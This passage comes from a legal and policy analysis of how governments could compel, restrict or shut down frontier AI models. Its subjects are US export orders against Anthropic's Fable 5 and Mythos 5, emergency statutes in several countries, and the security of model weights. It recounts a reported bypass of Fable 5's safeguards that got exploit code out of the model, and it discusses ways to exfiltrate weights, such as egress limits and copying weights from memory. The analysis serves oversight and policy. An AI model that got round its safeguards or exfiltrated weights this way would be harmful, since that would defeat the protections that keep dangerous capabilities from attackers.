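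The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines better illustrates the problem of a licence without disclosure. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID vaccine patents during the pandemic, which in effect gave every manufacturer a free licence, but it did not share its production methods. Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization, started from the publicly available genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine but had to work out much of the process itself. Its managing director said the company did not know some of the mixing times and conditions. In February 2022, Afrigen announced its own version, which then needed separate trials.

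India and South Africa had asked WTO members to suspend the rules on trade secrets as well as patents. In June 2022 the members agreed only to relax the patent rules for vaccines. Campaigners blamed secrecy for delaying production in poorer countries, while manufacturers argued that few factories could use the know-how safely without experienced staff to teach them. Afrigen's experience supports the campaigners' claim that secrecy delayed production, but it also shows that patents were not the main barrier.

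That barrier would be much lower for model weights. A vaccine maker has to teach people a process, whereas the three firms would need only the file and the means to run it. An order to disclose weights would therefore work much better than an order to disclose a vaccine process. It would also be more dangerous, because a thief could use stolen weights without the factory that a stolen vaccine recipe requires.

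### More defenders and more custodians

The case for sharing the flaw-finding model is strong in some respects. Three more firms would bring computing power the developer may lack and engineers who know different software. Hospitals would also no longer depend on a single supplier that could run out of capacity, suffer an attack or refuse to help.

But each firm that receives the weights has its own administrators, contractors and backups, and a thief needs to succeed against only one firm. Attackers could also use a model that finds flaws for defenders, so a theft could worsen the crisis that justified the sharing. The three firms might also use the weights to improve their own models. The developer would find this hard to detect and could reasonably demand much higher compensation than if only the military had a copy.

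The firms do not need to hold the weights to provide most of the defensive benefit. Anthropic was already letting selected organisations use Mythos without giving them its weights, and the three firms' engineers could work the same way. If the developer lacked computing power, it could rent some from the firms, although whoever controlled those machines might then have custody of a copy. Dependence on one supplier is the only concern that clearly requires weights outside the developer's control. One well-guarded reserve copy would address most of that concern at less risk than three copies in daily use by competitors.

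The government could also try to broker a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the section's antitrust protection could encourage laboratories to cooperate on safety, which they have avoided for fear of antitrust enforcement. In the example, the four companies could divide up the software they needed to search and share the flaws they found. If the developer refused to join, the government could instead issue a rated order for access.

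## Orders to restrict or shut down a model

Sharing a model that finds software flaws helps defenders only if attackers don't get it too. A government that worries more about the attackers may try to restrict the model or shut it down. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. No other emergency-style order against a frontier model has become public.

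### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

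The order did not stop Americans from using the models, but it did cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Rozenshtein relies on David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, for the government's account. According to Sacks, a company that both the administration and Anthropic trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon and called the export order a last resort.

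Anthropic considered the finding minor. According to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

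If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order removed very little danger, because attackers could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons to check it against. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon, though easier to reconcile with the administration's other complaint, that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously.

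The two sides also disagreed about how much imperfection a government should tolerate. Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and expects that somebody will eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It argues that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, developers could hardly release new models. An official could fairly reply that a narrow bypass may be an early sign of a wider one, and that it is easier to withdraw a model three days after its release than after thousands of businesses depend on it.

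On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

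By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to set aside significant computing power for official testing, but it did not promise to hand over any weights.

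### An export licence by letter

The Commerce Department regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as physical goods. The department normally lists the items that need a licence. It instead used an "is informed" letter against Anthropic, which skips public comment. It had earlier used the same method to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

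The rules also contain what Rozenshtein calls the deemed-export rule, which can require a firm to get a licence for technology that never leaves the country. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule concerns particular uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick did not explain in the letter what military intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

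Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned this basis in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. They also wanted to know whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, which is one of the facts in dispute.

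A developer has good reason to comply with an order before contesting it, because a wilful violation of the 2018 act carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

### Weights, answers and remote use

Export law covers weights best because the file is itself technology that someone can send abroad. A control on the weights could stop a developer from placing a copy in an overseas data centre or giving foreign staff access to the file. It would not restrict ordinary foreign users of Fable 5, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that the control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that alarmed the government.

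Commerce had no standing rule to rely on. A Biden-era regulation would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The export rules also exclude software that its owner has already distributed widely. The Harvard Law Review essay presents this exclusion as a plausible defense for Anthropic, but the argument seems weak for a model whose users receive only answers. It would be much stronger for open weights, which anyone can download.

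Some of a model's answers could count as exports too. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein notes that instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. On that theory, a developer would break the law if its model gave such instructions to a foreigner without a licence. But most answers contain no such information, so the government would have to show that the developer's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

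The hardest step is to treat remote use as an export. Commerce has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016 it explained that a "release" must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access alone does not count. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

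Commerce's best reply is that a model's answers can be used to copy its abilities through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious copying should not make a chatbot's answer an export. This seems right as a reading of the present rules, although distillation is a real security problem that Congress could reasonably decide to address.

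An order confined to what the law clearly covers would therefore have kept the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff, but foreign customers could still have used the model. The broader order amounted to a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check this data reliably, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. A government would then need another power to stop Americans from using a model.

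### Why a weak legal basis might still survive

The 2018 export act exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. The San Francisco court used the arbitrariness standard against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Without the exemption, those doubts about remote use might be enough for a developer to win.

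A developer could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, for example by punishing the developer for its speech. It could also argue that officials had acted entirely outside their statutory powers, but judges rarely accept this unless the violation is plain, and relying on a debatable reading of "release" probably isn't a plain violation. The developer would also struggle to make the government produce its technical evidence, because a court that cannot review whether a decision was reasonable has less need to see the evidence behind it.

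Short-lived orders are especially hard to challenge. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian employees had lost access, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which let the government argue that the case was moot. HSF Kramer suggests that other firms may also find cooperation faster than litigation. Cooperating is sensible for a company losing customers every day, but if every developer does it, no court will rule on whether remote use of a model is an export.

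### Emergency economic powers

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the government would find it easier to restrict remote use of a model under this act than to classify it as an export.

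The government would need to show a foreign interest in the property it blocked. It could probably point to an account held by a Chinese customer, but showing a foreign interest in an American developer's weights would be harder. Officials might cite the developer's foreign investors, although owning shares in a company does not normally mean owning its files.

The act also forbids the president to restrict the flow of "informational materials" across the border, and a model's written answers arguably count as such materials. Legion raised this limit in its lawsuit. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on the same limit to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Courts can also review the Treasury's sanctions decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer would have a better chance of defeating a sanction in court than an export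 letter.

Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. The president can vest property in the United States, making the government its owner, only when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. Even then, the property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. If a foreign developer had helped its government attack American power stations and kept a copy of its model in a Virginia data centre, the president might confiscate that copy. He could not use this power to take Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights.

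### Closing the connection under section 606

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 applies regardless of anyone's nationality. Its radio provisions let the president close stations after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress added wired communications in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, but with a stricter condition. The president must first proclaim that there is a war or threat of war involving the United States, and may then close "any facility or station for wire communication", or let a government department use or control it in return for just compensation.

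Almost all requests to a frontier model travel by cable at some point, so the president could cut off a developer's public service by closing the network facilities that connect it to the internet. He would have a weaker claim to close the data centre itself, because communication is incidental to its main job of computation, and a weaker claim still to the weights inside. If the data centre belongs to a cloud company, closing its network connections may also cut off other customers, such as hospitals and banks.

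Closing the connection would not delete the model. Staff inside the building could keep running it, and copies elsewhere would be unaffected. No president has used the section to shut down internet services, so applying it to AI would begin with a dispute over what a 1942 law about telephone and telegraph lines means today.

### Secrecy orders and atomic-energy classification

Officials may want to hide a discovery rather than stop a service. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The applicant may claim compensation, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. Such an order could cover a new training method or a way of attacking encryption, but only if somebody had applied for a patent. Developers protect their weights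 by keeping them secret, so there is usually no application to act on.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further within a narrow field. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

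A model that wrote out a workable bomb design might produce restricted data. If it did so reliably, the government could argue that the weights contained the design and that only people with the right clearance may hold them. If that argument succeeded, it would shut down a public model almost immediately, but no court has considered it, and it would not apply to a model that is dangerous because of its hacking ability.

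Ordinary classification covers more subjects, but it depends on the government's connection to the information. Under the executive order that governs it, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A developer's private research does not qualify merely because it is alarming. Research done under a government contract might qualify, so a voluntary partnership with an intelligence agency can give officials control over research that they would otherwise lack.

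### Voluntary review and the argument that it is licensing

Ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release so it can assess the model's hacking ability and other national security risks. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified testing process and decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered".

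Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. On the day of signing, however, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that classified tests and official determinations could turn voluntary review into gatekeeping.

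Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer describes reports that OpenAI was to release it first to a smaller group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns. Axios reported that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. No export order against GPT-5.6 has become public, and the government may not have needed one after what had just happened to Anthropic.

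The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events created "de facto licensing", because a request to delay a release is hard to refuse when the official making it can stop the release by letter. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) strengthens the claim by reporting that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and kept this closer control largely out of public view.

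The legal objection is that no published rule requires a developer to seek permission. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued before the Fable order that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that had no statute behind it. But the export act is a statute, and it keeps most challenges out of court. The government can therefore pressure developers case by case in ways it could not easily write into a general rule.

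"Licensing" also makes the arrangement sound better than it is, because developers bear most of the burdens of a licence without the security of holding one. A developer with a licence knows what it had to prove and can usually rely on the result. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Commerce still stopped the model three days after release. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

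### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked laboratories to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the first account, in which the New York Times described a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added Google to the laboratories involved. It reported that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every laboratory had complied.

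The companies have confirmed the discoveries but not the pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The companies also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

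According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research, let the agency see important findings first and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding. If they were, the government would have trouble finding a statute to authorize them. Export controls would not obviously apply until someone shared the research results with a foreigner, and an invention secrecy order requires a patent application. The NSA faced this difficulty in 1978, when the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after protests. The agency then turned to a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers before publication.

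Security is a good reason for some restriction. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and a method for attacking encryption may fit in a short document that is far easier to smuggle out than a file of weights. But the clearance rule would exclude many of the foreign experts at American laboratories, and one of Reuters' sources said some could lose access to their own research.

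The delay may also give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. A source put it at nearly two months for Anthropic, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories are pursuing the same questions, the pause has used up around two-thirds of that lead, at least in this field. The NSA's restrictions can make theft harder, but they cannot prevent independent discovery, and two American companies had just found weaknesses without each other's help.

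## Emergency powers in Britain, the European Union, France and China

American officials have had to interpret old industrial and export statutes broadly to apply them to frontier models. British and French ministers have broader emergency laws but few frontier developers to use them on. China has broad emergency laws and more frontier developers. The European Union has no general power to seize property, but it has a law written for inspecting and recalling models.

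### Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can use this power only in an emergency, which means an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to energy, money, communications and health services, so a large cyberattack would probably qualify. The regulations must also be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to meet that need.

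The regulations may authorise the requisition or confiscation of property, with or without compensation. If a court doubted that a weights file is property, ministers could still order the developer to supply it, because the Act does not limit their orders to particular categories of goods. They could also order a developer to serve hospitals first, share a model with security firms, retrain it or switch it off.

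A developer's best defence would be that the demand is disproportionate. The person making emergency regulations must declare them appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court can quash regulations that fail these tests. A demand for a copy of the weights looks disproportionate if the government could do the same work with the model on the developer's servers. The Convention also protects possessions, and the European Court of Human Rights normally expects compensation reasonably related to their value, so ministers could rarely rely on the option to take property without paying.

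The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. But a ministry that had copied the weights would still have them after the regulations lapsed, unless the regulations had required it to delete them.

Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers asked Parliament for a separate law instead. The Scottish Government describes the powers as "a last resort safety net" and warns that nobody can count on their use in a given situation.

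Some politicians want a standing power to stop dangerous AI. In a June 2026 debate, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Part 2 regulations could probably do the same, but officials would have to write them during the crisis. Members of the House of Lords made a similar proposal in September (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

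According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. That argument works well for a model served from California, but poorly for an attack run from a British data centre, which was one of Sobel's main concerns.

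In October the government proposed its own clause for the same bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes the clause as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. A company with no staff or assets in Britain could ignore a demand for inspection or testing, though it might lose its British customers. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed statutory access to models and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

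### The European Union

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) applies when a crisis disrupts trade and movement between member states. The Council, which represents national governments, must activate an emergency mode. The European Commission then needs a further legal act before it can issue priority-rated requests, which ask firms to provide crisis-relevant goods or services at a fair price, ahead of other work.

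These requests resemble American rated orders, but a firm may decline them. Once a firm accepts a request, it takes precedence over the firm's other contracts, and the Commission can fine the firm for not performing. The Commission could therefore ask, but not require, a developer to serve Europe's hospitals first.

The Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. For an evaluation, it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that some tests require them, but those tests could usually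 be run on the developer's machines without copying the weights.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act provides no compensation, since the Commission is enforcing a safety rule and acquires nothing.

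This is an explicit power to demand changes to a model, which American law lacks. But it is meant to reduce risk, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

Neither law lets the Commission take a copy of the weights for its own use, and the crisis licensing regulation excludes trade secrets. A European government that wanted a copy would have to rely on national law.

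### France

A French law of August 2023 rewrote the requisition rules in the Defence Code (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire*, 2023). The government can now requisition people, companies, goods and services by a decree of the council of ministers if there is a present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation, its population, territory or institutions, or one that triggers France's defence commitments abroad. The prime minister has a separate power for urgent defence needs. IRIS (2024), a French think tank, stresses that requisition is a last resort for when the state has no other adequate means.

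Mistral, a developer based in Paris, has published the weights of many of its models, and the army can download those. During a war, the army might also want a closed Mistral model on an isolated network. If Mistral already had a defence contract for the work, the 2023 law would let ministers order it to perform that contract ahead of other work. Without such a contract, ministers could requisition Mistral's services, but they would have to show that a purchase or ordinary access could not meet the need in time. That would be easier to show for an isolated network than for a ministry connected to the internet.

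French courts might have to decide whether a secret file counts as a "good", but the government could avoid much of that argument by requisitioning the company's work in installing and running the model. This is a large advantage over American requisition, which does not apply to people. French officials could force Mistral to help as well as take its file, though they could not make unwilling researchers do good work.

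The French state compensates material, direct and certain losses. In the earlier example, where a military copy cost a developer $0.4 billion in expected sales, French officials could argue that future sales were not certain. Administrative courts now decide such disputes. The reform repealed the rule that had sent them to civil courts, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. A developer could also ask an administrative judge to suspend a plainly unlawful order. The judge should rule within 48 hours, but the state could finish copying before the ruling.

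IRIS notes that French governments have hardly used requisition since the Fifth Republic began in 1958. There is therefore little evidence of how judges would apply these rules to software.

### China

China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. The national legislature's standing committee can order full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests" are threatened. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, points out that the law does not define development interests and thinks they could include freedom from sanctions or export controls. The Institute for the Study of War, in *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, also expects that China could invoke the law short of war.

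The National People's Congress' April draft, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), shows how the law might apply to model weights. Once mobilisation begins, local governments may requisition "civilian resources" if reserves cannot meet the need in time. The draft defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which does not clearly cover a weights file. Another article names software and data explicitly, and requires firms that supply them for military research, production or maintenance to serve those needs first. An arms manufacturer that needed a model could therefore have a clearer claim to it than an official relying on requisition.

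The same draft lets officials impose controls on information networks and convert requisitioned resources to meet military requirements, which might include retraining a model. A company that refuses to hand over its resources can be forced to do so and fined, and in serious cases prosecuted.

The final law added expropriation, which Kwiatkowski distinguishes from requisition because the state keeps what it takes. The state could already "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilisation, with fair compensation for direct economic losses, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), so the addition changed less than several commentators suggested. The distinction also matters less for weights, because the state can copy them. An owner who thought the payment too low would have little recourse because Chinese courts are not meaningfully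 independent of the Communist Party, as noted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*.

Hoffman concludes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that Chinese law treats models such as Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilise. But the army doesn't need a mobilisation order to get Kimi K3, because Moonshot has published the weights. The law would be more useful for getting unreleased models and the computing power to run them. Even then, mobilisation might not go smoothly. Domino Theory cites Chinese research estimating that the country's huge drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of wartime needs, largely because civilian firms are hard to mobilise.

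Chinese officials may never need to invoke the law to obtain a model. China's 2017 intelligence law already requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and developers need regulators' approval to offer a chatbot to the public. New rules also stop companies in sensitive industries from sending technical staff abroad without permission, according to Nation Thailand. A developer that depends on officials this much has good reason to hand over a model when they ask. Such requests would leave little public record, so outsiders cannot tell how often they happen. American officials also have informal leverage, but Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in at least one court.

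The table sets out what each government could plausibly demand. Most of these uses are untested.

| Demand | Britain | European Union | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve it first | Yes, by emergency regulation | By request, which the firm may decline | Yes, by priority order or requisition | Yes, by priority supply or requisition |
| Hand over a copy | Yes, if proportionate | No clear power | Probably, by requisition | Probably, and informal pressure may be enough |
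| Share with third parties | Yes, if proportionate | Patents only, in a crisis | Possibly, if national needs require it | Probably, for military suppliers |
| Change the model or its terms | Possibly, if proportionate | Only to comply with the AI Act or reduce systemic risk | Possibly, by requisitioning the firm's services | Possibly, under the conversion rules |
| Restrict or stop it | Yes, but only by emergency regulation | Yes, under the AI Act | Unclear under requisition law | Yes, through network controls or ordinary regulation |

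### An American model in a French data centre

Suppose an American developer runs a closed model near Paris, in a data centre owned by the French subsidiary of an American cloud company. During a cyberattack, the French government orders a copy of the weights.

French law applies to the building, the machines and the subsidiary, whoever owns the model. The government could therefore send its order to the cloud company, which holds the file, and leave the developer to claim compensation. A 1959 treaty between France and the United States requires just compensation when either country expropriates property owned by the other's companies. The treaty might give the developer a better claim than the Defence Code does.

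American law also applies, because US export rules can cover American technology after it has left the country. No standing rule requires a licence for weights, but the Commerce Department could send the developer an "is informed" letter forbidding it to release them to the French government. The developer would then risk prosecution in France if it refused to hand over the weights and in the United States if it complied. A court in one country might take the other country's order into account, but the developer could not rely on that.

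A similar conflict arose in 2013, when American prosecutors used a warrant to demand emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover them. Congress changed the law in 2018, so American providers must now produce data they control wherever they store it. The United States and France can therefore both demand the same file, the United States from the company that controls it and France from the company that runs the machines.

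The developer can make the French order much harder to carry out by encrypting the stored weights, keeping the keys in the United States and releasing them only to servers that prove they are running approved software. Officials who seized the disks would then get an unreadable file. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone who controls an ordinary server may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide a program's data from the machine's operator, makes this more difficult, but a state that has the hardware and plenty of time may still succeed.

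The developer could also withdraw the keys and shut the service down. This would mainly be a contractual matter before an order arrives, but afterwards it might be a crime, and employees in France would be the easiest people to prosecute. Keys that expire unless the developer renews them would reduce this risk, but French customers might not want a service that can stop working in a crisis.

Those customers may prefer a "sovereign" cloud, which local staff can run without American help. This would protect them if the American government ordered a shutdown like the one in June 2026, provided that the French operator also had the keys. The same arrangement would make it far easier for the French government to take a copy of the weights.

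A developer that fears seizure can keep its newest weights at home and send only the models' outputs to Europe. France could still restrict the developer's business, but it could not copy weights stored elsewhere. The developer would lose customers that require local processing, so it might place older or less dangerous models in Europe and accept the risk of seizure for those. Kwiatkowski recommends that foreign businesses in China reduce their exposure before a mobilisation order, because they may not have time afterwards.

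## How a forced transfer changes the risk of theft

A government that takes a copy of a model's weights must also guard it. The effect on the overall risk of theft depends largely on whether the company keeps its own copy. If it does, thieves have a second target, even if the agency's security is better than the company's. If the company gives up its copy, better security at the agency could reduce the risk.

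### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a set of protections is likely to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and many dishonest insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 the operations that those states treat as a top priority. The report describes the SL3 attacker as about ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, and the SL5 attacker as about a thousand specialists with up to $1 billion and several years.

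RAND's security levels cover bribery and break-ins as well as hacking. Its researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Even the top level, SL5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write detailed requirements for that level, defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation.

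The leading American laboratories are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Reuters could not verify the story. Outsiders can easily misjudge defences they cannot see, but Anthropic's own account is consistent with the reviews' main finding.

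In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that its protections were meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the document, lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole.

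Nobody appears to have published a comparable grade for a government system. US officials approve a network to hold information up to a certain classification, such as secret or top secret, but that approval does not specify which attackers the network could stop. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) urged the White House to commission standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5. Without such grades, anyone claiming that an agency would guard weights better has to base the claim on the agency's people, methods and record.

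### From copying to disposal

Suppose an agency orders a developer to deliver a model the size of Kimi K3, about 1.56 terabytes, for use on a classified network.

To make the copy, the developer has to suspend some of its own protections. Limits on outgoing data work because the file is so large. If the servers holding the weights could send out only 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than two weeks instead of the 21 minutes a fast connection takes, giving the company more time to notice. A lawful transfer needs an exception to the limit, which gives the engineers who prepare the copy and the managers who approve it a new opportunity to steal the weights. Somebody also has to remember to close the exception afterwards.

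The file can travel over a private link or on encrypted drives. A courier cannot read an encrypted drive, so the risk of theft comes from the people who hold the keys. An isolated network has no connection to the developer, so agency staff also have to carry the file to it and check the file for malicious software, probably on a machine that can read it.

Once the agency stores the weights, the system administrators and backup staff can access them. Some of these people may be cleared employees of a cloud company rather than officials, because Amazon and Microsoft run classified clouds for US agencies.

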